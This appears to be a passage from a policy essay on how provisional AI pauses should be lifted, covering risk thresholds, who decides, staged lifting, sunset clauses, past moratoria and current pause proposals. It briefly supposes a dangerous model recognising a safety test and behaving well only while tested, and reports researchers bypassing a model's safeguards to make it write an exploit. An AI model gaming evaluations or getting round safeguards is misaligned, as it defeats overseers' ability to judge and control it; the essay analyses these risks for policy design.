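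The threshold can also be very low. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today and compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With safe superintelligence, medicine might extend that to 1,400 years. Each person would lose 40 years in a fatal launch and 1,360 years through a needless refusal. Under the rule above, the launch needs only about a 3 percent chance of being safe. If superintelligence added 20 years to the average life instead, the launch would need a 67 percent chance.

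A provisional restriction changes this calculation because the alternative to lifting it now is another review, perhaps in a year. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, according to Carlsmith. If each of them would otherwise have lived another 1,400 years, a needless year of waiting means losing about 10 years of life per person on average. If a year of research would settle whether the launch was safe, the threshold rises from 3 percent to about 80 percent without any change in values. Reviews therefore affect how demanding the lifting criterion should be, because *H* covers only the time until the next one.

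Research will rarely settle the matter in a year, so Carlsmith looks at how quickly the risk is falling. On fairly simple assumptions, another year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. In Bostrom's fuller model, too, the best delay depends on how quickly safety improves. A long delay is unnecessary if safety improves very quickly and achieves little if it hardly improves. The longest delays are best when the rate of improvement is between these extremes, and most of them are under ten years.

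These calculations count mainly the interests of people alive today. Anyone who gives great weight to future generations will put *U* much higher, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Carlsmith gives them substantial weight and favours a delay of at least a few years if governments could manage it well.

### Leaving the decision to scientists

Scientists can estimate *p*, but their training does not qualify them to choose *U* and *H* for everyone else. A statute that ends a pause "when scientists agree that AI is safe" implicitly gives them the political choice of what counts as safe enough.

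In the beef hormone case, the WTO's Appellate Body similarly distinguished the state of the evidence from the government's chosen level of protection. For an AI pause, *U*/(*U* + *H*) can express that level as a number.

A panel of scientists could publish its estimate of the probability, with the range of opinion among its members. The legislature would set the required probability beforehand, and a regulator would compare the two. This would partly answer Majone's complaint that authorities can keep calling a risk too high indefinitely. Politicians may be reluctant to write down that they accept a 1 percent chance of disaster, but they accept some chance whenever they lift a restriction.

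The two roles cannot be separated completely. Scientists also have to decide how many dangerous models a test may wrongly pass, and a stricter test wrongly fails more safe ones. Philosophers of science call this the problem of inductive risk. The panel should explain such choices and show how different ones would change its estimate.

Developers are a poor choice to judge whether the threshold has been reached, because they receive much of the profit from lifting a pause while everyone shares the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors should accept even more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei's own plan would have outside evaluators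 confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety.

Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, show how the choice of judge depends on the legal arrangement. In their scheme, a frontier model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities triggers a pause by its developer and by others with similar models. Someone then has to decide when work may resume:

| Arrangement | Who decides when work resumes |
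|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all developers | The auditor |
| Pause required by law | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think a single auditor comes close to the best balance between desirability and feasibility, partly because an auditor is less biased than a developer. A joint decision by competitors might break antitrust law. A regulator is the natural choice to judge when a pause imposed by statute should end, since courts and the legislature can hold it to account.

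### When nobody can meet the condition

A pause is in effect a ban if nobody can meet the criterion for lifting it. The EU courts have already ruled out one such criterion, a requirement to prove that there is no risk. Carlsmith similarly warns against demanding a formal proof of safety or a nearly complete consensus, because other dangers continue during a pause and safe AI might reduce some of them.

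A condition can also sound moderate but be impossible to meet. Suppose scientists think a model is 90 percent likely to be safe, and the law requires 99 percent. The odds of safety have to rise from 9:1 to 99:1, so the new evidence must be 11 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A test that every safe model passes would be enough if dangerous models passed it at most one time in 11. But if a dangerous model can recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, it may pass almost every time. The regulator would then learn almost nothing from a pass, and repeating the same test would not help.

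Adding conditions can have the same effect. If a statute sets five independent conditions, and a safe technology has an 80 percent chance of meeting each by a certain date, it has only a 33 percent chance of meeting all five by then.

Supporters of a very strict condition can reply that some risks justify a ban. If a mistake could kill everyone, *U* may be so large that no available evidence would reach the threshold. Finke mentions proposals never to develop certain levels of AI capability. Such proposals would need no relaxation condition. Neither the mathematics nor the precautionary principle rules out a permanent ban.

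A legislature that wants a ban should say so and argue that the danger justifies giving up the benefits indefinitely, rather than only until more research is done. If it wants a provisional measure instead, it should be able to describe at least one result that would loosen the restriction and a study that could produce that result. If scientists later find that no such study is possible, the legislature should reconsider whether it still wants the restriction on those terms.

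### Lifting in steps

A regulator that raises the limit a little at a time does not have to prove that all future AI is safe. Carlsmith prefers this to a single pause after which the race resumes. Developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability, and the regulator could adjust the standard if unapproved projects were catching up. Some companies had already adopted a version of this idea, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it delays its work until they are.

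For an AI pause, the process might work like this:

1. The regulator accepts a developer's safety case and lets it use three times as much training compute as before.
2. Outside teams test the new model while the developer keeps it on its own secure computers.
3. If the model passes, the developer may release it, and the regulator considers the next increase.
4. If the model fails, the old limit returns and the developer stops using the model.

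Lifting restrictions in small steps lowers the confidence required only if it reduces the potential damage by more than it reduces the benefit. If a step brings a tenth of the benefit of full lifting and a mistake does a tenth of the damage, the required confidence, *U*/(*U* + *H*), stays the same. Testers can limit the damage further if they catch a mistake early. If the damage falls to a hundredth while the benefit stays at a tenth, a 99 percent threshold drops to about 91 percent. Small steps would help much less if a model could become uncontrollable within a single step, before anyone had tested it.

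The regulator also has to account for improvements in training methods. If those methods become three times as efficient in a year and the regulator then triples the compute cap, developers can train models that would have needed nine times the original cap a year earlier.

A regulator can also lift restrictions in stages by type of capability. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes limiting the most dangerous capabilities, above all the ability to do AI research, and encouraging the most helpful ones. For example, a regulator could first permit large models that only predict how drugs behave in the body, and keep the limit on models that can design other AI systems. Developers would then have an incentive to describe general models as narrow ones, so the regulator would have to test what each model can do.

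The statute should say in advance when the limit returns. Alaga and Schuett suggest a stricter standard for resuming work than for stopping it. For example, if a model triggers a pause by completing 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, its developer might have to bring that rate below 5 percent on a larger and more varied set. A stricter standard prevents the industry from repeatedly stopping and starting because a model is close to the threshold, and makes it harder for a developer to pass by making a small change aimed at one test.

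The power to restore the limit may be worth little without clear triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's promise to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying what would make a pause necessary. Triggers for an AI pause could include a failed test, as well as the incidents and failed safeguards that would prompt an early review. However, Alaga and Schuett note that a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up. An independent team should therefore confirm a failed test result before the limit returns for everyone.

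Restoring the limit works only if developers can still withdraw the models they built while it was looser. They can cut off access to a model that runs on their own computers, but they cannot recall one that other people have downloaded. The regulator should therefore forbid developers from publishing the weights of a newly permitted model, the numbers needed to run a copy, until it is confident that it will not have to restore the limit.

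## What happens when the period ends: expiry, renewal and past moratoria

If nobody acts, a restriction with a sunset clause expires on its end date, while one with a review clause stays in force after its review date. This default can matter more than what most legislators think of the restriction.

### Who has to win the vote

Suppose four bodies must agree before anything changes: a committee, two chambers and a president. Each is 80 percent likely to want a restriction on AI to continue. With a sunset clause, all four have to vote for renewal, so the restriction survives with probability 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. With a review clause, all four have to vote for repeal, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. Opinion is the same in both cases. (The calculation treats the four decisions as independent. Real institutions influence each other, which would narrow the gap.)

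The default also determines who has to make concessions. Under a sunset clause, any of the four bodies can refuse to renew the restriction until its supporters agree to something that body wants, such as a higher compute threshold. Under a review clause, the developers and their allies have to persuade all four to lift the restriction.

A sunset clause can work against developers, because legislators who dislike the prospect of expiry may accept a stricter rule than they want. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled this kind of bargaining in 1978. Suppose strictness runs from 0 (no rule) to 10 (a complete stop). The legislator with the deciding vote wants a 4, and the committee that writes the renewal bill wants a 9. If the alternative is expiry, at 0, the legislator will accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is. If the alternative is a moderate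 rule at 5, the committee can't get anything stricter than 5. A restriction that would lapse entirely can therefore be easier to renew in a strict form than one that would revert to a moderate rule.

Nine restrictions show how these defaults have worked in practice.

| Restriction | Stated end | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, adopted 1982 | None, but a reassessment by 1990 | Still in force |
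| Genetically modified crops in Switzerland, 2005 | November 2010 | Five extensions, the latest to the end of 2030 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Adoption of a new policy | Lifted in December 2017 |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2025 | A new policy, due in 120 days | Officials missed the deadline and the suspension continued |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors, 2011 | Three months | Permanent closure |
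| Facial recognition in Californian police body cameras, 2020 | 1 January 2023 | Lapsed |
| Biometric technology in New York schools, 2020 | July 2022 or official authorisation, whichever came later | A ban on facial recognition in 2023 |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | None at first, then a list of conditions | Service restored after four weeks |
| Two Anthropic models, 2026 | "Until further notice" | Access restored after 19 days |

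### Whales and Swiss crops

In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, in which governments set catch limits, voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The members promised to assess the effects "by 1990 at the latest" and to consider new limits. But the zero limits had no end date, and changing them takes three quarters of the votes cast.

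The commission's scientists did much of what the members had asked. By the early 1990s they had estimated several populations, including about 760,000 minke whales in the Antarctic, and designed a cautious method for setting catch limits from uncertain data. In 1993 the commission declined to adopt the method, and the chairman of its Scientific Committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the members accepted it in principle but made its use conditional on inspection rules, which they never agreed on.

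Some governments opposed whaling regardless of the scientific evidence. The demand for inspections was still reasonable, because Soviet fleets had killed about 180,000 whales without reporting them, as Russian scientists revealed in the 1990s.

The moratorium does not bind the main commercial whaling countries. Norway objected to it from the start and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission, returned in 2002 with a reservation, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. Japan left in 2019, the year after members voted 41 to 27 against its proposal for limited commercial catches.

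In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops. It still allowed field trials for research, as well as GM food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal biosafety committee (SECB).

Within a week the government commissioned a research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants. EKAH, the federal ethics committee on biotechnology, reports that the programme had 29 projects and 12 million francs, most of which went on field experiments with modified wheat. But the projects started only in autumn 2007 and were to run for five years, so they could not finish before the moratorium ended. This gave the government a strong reason for renewal, and it asked for three more years so that the researchers could finish "without political pressure", according to the Swiss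 Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"*.

In August 2012 the researchers reported "no risk of any kind for health or the environment", according to TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians*. They also found only a modest economic benefit for farmers, as Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants* reports. Parliament extended the moratorium anyway, first to 2017 and then to 2021, 2025 and 2030.

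The reasons for extending the Swiss moratorium on GM crops changed. The farmers' association did not want to give up a competitive edge, according to TagesWoche's *GM plants represent low risk, say scientists*. In 2016 the government cited doubts about growing GM and conventional crops side by side. It offered to write rules for GM farming if consumers became more accepting of GM crops and farmers showed real interest, according to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*.

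By 2024, the reason for extending Switzerland's genetic engineering moratorium was that the government did not have ready a draft law on gene editing, which Parliament had requested by the middle of that year. A Senate committee wanted two more years because expiry would create a "legal vacuum", Swissinfo reported. The government argued for five. The lower house agreed to five years by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, and nobody in the Senate voted against.

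"Vacuum" was a strong word, since anyone marketing a GM crop would still have needed a federal licence. But the argument worked much as Romer and Rosenthal's model predicts, because legislators who might have preferred milder rules could choose only between renewal and expiry. By then the moratorium was closer to a farm policy than a precaution. Parliament is entitled to such a policy, but further research on health and the environment was unlikely to end the moratorium.

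### Gain-of-function research and German reactors

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Funding would resume once the government had adopted a new policy on this "gain-of-function" research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) halted 21 projects and later let 10 of them continue.

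Officials commissioned a study of risks and benefits, which was more than a thousand pages long, and a board of biosecurity advisers made recommendations in 2016. In December 2017 the health department adopted a procedure for reviewing such experiments before funding them, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months. The pause ended because the government now had a way to decide about the experiments one at a time, although nobody had shown that they were safe.

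An executive order by President Trump suspended funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research again in May 2025. Funding could resume only once a new policy was in place, and the order gave officials 120 days to write it. They missed the deadline in early September, and the suspension continued into 2026. Meanwhile, NIH had halted dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order set no penalty for lateness, and the burden of the delay fell on researchers who had no power to finish the policy.

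Germany's nuclear moratorium had a much shorter deadline. In 2010 the government had extended the working lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension for three months, and regulators ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down for those three months while experts reviewed safety.

The Reactor Safety Commission reported in May that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, though not all could withstand the crash of a large aircraft. A separate ethics commission, which also considered whether the country could manage without nuclear power, recommended ending it within a decade. When the three months ran out in June, the operators left the reactors off because a law to close them was already before parliament. Parliament passed the law on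 30 June by 513 votes to 79. Eight reactors never restarted, and Germany's last three closed in April 2023.

In 2013 the highest administrative court in the state of Hesse ruled that the moratorium order against the Biblis plant was unlawful, partly because regulators had not given its owner a hearing. By then a new law kept the plant closed, so the owner could seek damages but could not reopen it.

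### Facial recognition and ChatGPT

California banned facial recognition in police body cameras from January 2020. The original bill had no end date, but legislators added one before they passed it. The law did not require a study. A bill to continue the ban failed in 2022, and the ban lapsed on 1 January 2023 before anyone had gathered evidence on whether it was still needed.

From December 2020, New York law barred schools from buying or using facial recognition or other biometric technology until July 2022 or until the state education commissioner authorised it, whichever came later. The law required the state's technology office to study the subject first. The office's report came out in August 2023, more than a year after the earliest possible end date, but the moratorium stayed in force during the delay because the commissioner still had to approve any use.

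The office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh its benefits. It cited higher error rates for children and for people of colour, and noted that most school shooters are current students, whom the technology would identify as students. In September 2023 the commissioner permanently banned facial recognition and let school districts decide about other biometric technology, such as fingerprint readers. Of the nine cases, the research most clearly shaped the decision in this one.

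Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. On 12 April the authority gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data in training, and ask users to confirm their age. OpenAI made enough changes to restore the service on 28 April. It still had to add a stronger age check, and the investigation continued. In December 2024 the authority announced a fine of €15 million, which OpenAI challenged in court.

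### The export controls on two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both for everyone.

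Lutnick's letter gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had used the method to make the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw.

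The legal basis was doubtful too. Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, and on a power to set "interim controls" on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering someone's prompts counts as exporting a model. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made the same argument.

The government never published what Anthropic had to do to get the models back. The known facts come mostly from leaked letters and from the company:

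- **A new safeguard.** In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that it trained a filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99 percent of the time. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong.
- **Partial lifting.** On 26 June Lutnick allowed approved organisations to use Mythos 5. There were more than 100 of them, all American companies or federal agencies, reports Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
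- **Promises about the future.** When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, the letter recorded that Anthropic would look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to new models and computing power for their research.

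It is unclear which of these steps the government required and which Anthropic offered. The filter addressed the specific complaint, but the promises went well beyond it. A company that doesn't know what will end a restriction has reason to offer more than the risk warrants, especially when it is preparing to go public, as Anthropic was.

The original danger is also disputed. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. It had an obvious interest in this result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, the Atlantic Council reports. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it, according to S&P Global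 (2026).

The government did not require the models to be impossible to trick. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls such a standard unattainable, and Anthropic agrees. If the government had required it, the models might never have become available again.

Italy's restriction lasted about as long as the American one, but Italy published its conditions while the restriction was in force, so other AI companies could check their own products against them. The American episode gave later companies much less guidance. The US government's later framework for reviewing frontier models before release was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

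The Atlantic Council article proposes that emergency orders of this kind should require a written finding of broad, continuing harm, shared with Congress within 48 hours, and should expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The June restriction lasted only 19 days, so the expiry rule would not have ended it sooner. The rule would still have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks, because the company would have known that the order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. For everyone else, the written finding would have mattered more than the expiry rule.

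### What the cases can support

These nine restrictions can't show how often a pause becomes permanent, because they are not a random sample. They are well known, often because people fought over them for years, and a moratorium that ends quickly and quietly is easy to forget. In 1974, for example, biologists agreed to hold off on some recombinant DNA experiments, and within a year a conference at Asilomar in California had replaced the moratorium with safety guidelines.

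Past moratoria show that setting an end date does not ensure that a restriction will end. California's ban lapsed on schedule, while Switzerland has extended its moratorium on GM crops past five deadlines. One likely reason for the Swiss extensions is that farmers there had little use for GM crops, so almost nobody in the country had a financial reason to want the moratorium to end.

Reassuring evidence was not enough by itself to lift any of the nine restrictions. The Swiss and whaling restrictions stayed in place despite the research and the whale counts, and Germany closed its reactors despite the review. The tests of Anthropic's new filter come closest to an exception, but the company also made promises alongside them. Evidence can end a restriction, as it did for American blood donors, but there the agency that judged the evidence also had the power to act on it. The whaling scientists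 had to persuade three quarters of the voting governments, many of which had other reasons to object to whaling.

The two quickest restorations, in Italy and in the Anthropic case, followed complaints about something a company could fix within weeks. An AI pause based on fear of losing control of future models would have no such fix, so these cases are little help in estimating how long it would last.

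Deadlines for officials were weak when missing them had no consequence. The 2025 gain-of-function policy was late, as was the German parliament's fracking review. The Swiss government's late bill became a reason to extend the moratorium. Under New York's law, the state also faced no consequence for being late, though the delay did protect students from a technology that nobody had yet assessed.

### The fear that a pause becomes permanent

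Critics of an AI pause expect legislators to keep extending it. It may be impossible to prove that an advanced model has no hidden aims, and computing power would build up during the pause, so ending it would look more dangerous each year. People who benefit from the pause, such as workers worried about their jobs, might also defend it for reasons unrelated to the original risk. The Swiss farmers' competitive edge suggests that this last worry is realistic.

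However, demand for AI is far stronger than Swiss demand for GM crops was. Some of the world's most valuable companies and many of their customers would want the pause to end. In the United States, these companies would have a good chance of blocking a renewal. For the same reason, the whaling moratorium is a poor guide to a national pause, but it is a better guide to a treaty that a minority of governments could keep in force.

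A long restriction may be right if the danger persists. It is more worrying when legislators renew a restriction for reasons they would not have accepted at the start.

Requiring new evidence for each renewal, as the Atlantic Council article suggests for emergency orders, would make that harder. But the same rule could end an AI pause too early. If a year of honest research left the danger as uncertain as before, there would be no new evidence of harm, and the pause would lapse even though the original reason for it still held. Requiring a new published assessment instead avoids this problem, because the assessors can conclude that the old evidence still justifies the pause. They would also have to say openly if the reason had changed.

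### The fear that developers will wait it out

The opposite worry is that a fixed end date gives developers no reason to do anything but prepare for it. They could stockpile chips and training data, design their next models, and start the largest training runs they can afford as soon as the restriction expires.

A fixed end date weakens the incentive to do safety research. Suppose resuming development is worth $100 million a month to a company, and $300 million of safety research would end the pause six months early by satisfying a lifting criterion. The company would gain $600 million, so it should pay for the research. If the pause ends on a fixed date whatever the research shows, the same work would not end it sooner, and the company would need another reason to fund it.

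A known end date also makes stockpiling chips cheaper. A company can have them delivered the week before it can resume, instead of holding them idle while they lose value.

None of the nine cases tests this fear well, because no company in them stood to gain a decisive lead by being ready on the day the restriction ended. California comes closest. Axon, the leading maker of police body cameras, had ruled out facial recognition in 2019 on the advice of its ethics board. It did not start a trial with police until almost three years after the ban lapsed in 2023, and that trial was in Edmonton, Canada. Frontier AI companies compete much more closely, so Axon's restraint is only weak evidence of how they would behave.

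A restriction on release would do even less to stop preparation. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that acting just before a model's release doesn't slow development. The company can build the next model while officials argue about the current one.

Stockpiles of chips matter less if the legislature lifts the pause in stages, or if a licensing law would still apply after the pause ends, as in Switzerland. In either case, a company would not be free to use all the chips it had stockpiled.

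Developers also have to consider that legislators may renew the pause. Suppose a one-year pause has a 60 percent chance of renewal each year. It will last two and a half years on average, and a company that stockpiles for the first deadline will probably be disappointed. As renewal becomes more likely, developers gain less by waiting but have more reason to fear that the pause will become permanent. A legislature can reduce both problems by making renewal depend on the results of safety research. If good results cut the chance of renewal from 60 to 20 percent, the average length falls to 15 months, but if developers only wait, it stays at two and a half years.

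## How current AI pause proposals provide for their own end

None of the main AI pause proposals of 2025 and 2026 has all six working parts of a provisional measure. Some would stop AI development without requiring any research into it. The bill with the best research programme would stop very little development. Most of the proposals would stay in force unless someone acted to end them.

### The proposals and their status

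The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, organised the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task) until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely.

A month later Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under this draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and research that leads towards superintelligence.

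The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a scenario meant as a recommendation. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Superintelligence arrives about ten years later than it otherwise would.

Three bills in the US Congress take different approaches. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025, which would make developers submit their most advanced models for government testing. Senator Bernie Sanders's Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) went to the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. In September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which did not yet have a bill number, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed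 by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

Unless they pass first, all three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The next Congress may be more receptive, since House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has said that AI regulation would be a top priority for his party's new majority, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). President Trump could still veto a bill, and he told the United Nations in September that the United States opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

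In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" but proposes a law that could block particular models. Anthropic has also delayed some of its own work.

| Proposal | What it restricts | Research duty | Review date | Lifting criteria | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | None | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated | Prohibition stays |
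| MIRI treaty draft | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research towards superintelligence | Tests on permitted models | A technical body reviews the limits | A general aim: until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk | Member governments and the technical body | Limits stay |
| Plan A | AI development, slowed and then paused | Safety research during the slowdown | None fixed by law, as it is a scenario | Restart in 2040 | The US and Chinese governments | Does not arise in a scenario |
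| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Releasing models above 10²⁶ operations without government testing | The Energy Department tests models | A plan for permanent oversight within 360 days | None | Congress | Programme ends after seven years |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Quarterly reports on the data centres | None | Laws that meet listed aims and expressly end the moratorium | Congress | Moratorium stays |
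| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: pause | Developing systems at or above 10²⁵ operations | The new department monitors frontier AI | None in the sponsors' summary | A fully staffed department with clear rules | In effect, the department | Pause stays |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: ban | Superintelligence | As above | None in the sponsors' summary | None | Congress, by repeal | Ban stays |
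| Amodei's proposed law | Models past capability thresholds; using a new model to improve the next | Risk assessments and outside tests | With each new frontier model | Matching gains in safety; for the waiting period, 60 to 90 days | A government agency | The waiting period ends, but a blocked model stays blocked |
| Anthropic's training delay | Training its next model | Alignment and security work | January 2027 | The company is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic | Training can start |
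| Company halt pledges | Developing a model the company can't operate safely | Building the missing safeguards | None | Adequate safeguards | The company | Halt stays |

### From a six-month pause to an open-ended one

The 2023 letter called for laboratories and outside experts to use the six-month pause to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The protocols were meant to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This was a very demanding standard for six months' work, and no major laboratory paused to attempt it.

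The 2025 statement sets conditions for lifting the prohibition but does not ask anyone to produce the evidence on which scientists might agree. It leaves this out because the organisers wanted support from people who agree on little else, and every added detail loses a petition some supporters. A government that copied the statement into law would have to add the missing provisions itself.

Public buy-in would be as hard to define as scientific consensus. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published at about the same time as the statement, 64 percent of American adults said superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Better evidence could change the minds of the first group but not the second. A legislature that used a poll as a criterion for lifting restrictions would need to ask about the two positions separately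 and settle the wording of the question long before anyone knew which result they wanted.

### The treaty draft and the ten-year plan

Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks, but the draft gives no test for when governments have achieved this.

The draft lets a technical body require tests on models that developers train within the limits and use the results to revise those limits. But these tests are much better at showing that a limit is too loose than that it is too strict. Finding that a permitted model is dangerous would be a clear reason to lower the limit, while finding that it is harmless would be little evidence about the safety of a model that took a thousand times as many operations to train. The treaty would therefore tend to get stricter, which may well be right given how fast training methods improve, but its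 members would need some other kind of research before they could relax it.

Plan A, by contrast, has a restart date, but it is a scenario, so the AI Futures Project could decide that safety research in the story had gone well enough by 2040. A real government would have to assess the actual research in 2039 before deciding whether to keep to the date. Independent scientists could help, because the plan would make AI research public enough for them to examine the arguments that a system is safe.

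The long timetable also depends on cooperation lasting. The pause alone lasts five years, whereas Gan's baseline agreement between rivals stops working after 18.9 months. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to the scenario, suggests that it may be better to start with American regulation than to wait for an international agreement, as the scenario does. A domestic law would be easier to revise if the research went badly or the other country refused to join.

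### A moratorium that only Congress can end

The data centre bill specifies how its moratorium would end in more detail than any other proposal. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress enacted one or more laws that met a list of aims, and one of those laws expressly ended the moratorium.

The U.S. Senate text contains eight main requirements. One addresses the danger from AI itself by requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity". Two would protect workers from losing their jobs to AI and give them a share of the wealth it creates. The other five apply to future data centres, which could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and nearby communities would need the power to reject them.

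The list has limited legal force because one Congress cannot bind the next. A later Congress could end the moratorium in a single sentence without meeting any of the eight requirements. The list matters politically because it shows what the sponsors want in exchange for ending the moratorium. It would also have an effect if Congress met only some of the requirements. For example, if Congress created a strict approval system for AI products but could not agree on sharing wealth, the moratorium would continue unless Congress explicitly ended it. It would do so even though the country now had the protection against dangerous AI that the bill demands.

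The bill would require the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each AI data centre's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and finances, and would let it check the figures through subpoenas and inspections. This information would be useful for the five requirements about data centres, but it would not help anyone judge whether AI threatens humanity. Japan's government had the same problem when it kept receiving fruit data that did not bear on the question at issue.

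The bill's export controls would last longer than the moratorium. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without laws comparable to those on the list. A country could have the controls lifted by passing such laws, but the bill doesn't end them for other countries, even after American construction resumes.

A halt to new data centres would stop computing power from building up, at least in the United States, though it would not stop anyone from training a model on existing chips. Forethought tentatively prefers roughly this kind of pause. Lifting it would be less dangerous than lifting a pause on training that had let unused chips accumulate for years. The sponsors don't make this argument, but it is one of the better ones for their bill.

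### A pause until the regulator is ready

The September bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a pause on less capable systems. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. It would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

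The pause would therefore last until a licensing system replaces it. Nobody would have to show that advanced AI is safe before the pause ends, because the department would examine the evidence afterwards, one company or model at a time. Developers would submit plans before starting work and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call. The American pause on gain-of-function research ended in much the same way in 2017, once officials had a procedure for reviewing experiments.

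That pause took 38 months to end, and the 2025 pause missed its deadline. Sanders and Casar's summary contains no deadline. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 by merging 22 existing agencies. An AI department would have far less to build on, and would compete with the companies it regulated to hire from the same small group of experts.

The "fully staffed" requirement could also be manipulated. A president who wanted to end the pause could create a department with thirty employees, declare it fully staffed and publish a few pages of rules, while a Senate that wanted to prolong the pause could refuse to confirm the department's leaders. The new rules would be a better test than the staff numbers, especially if the department had to show it could apply them, for example by completing a trial review of an existing model.

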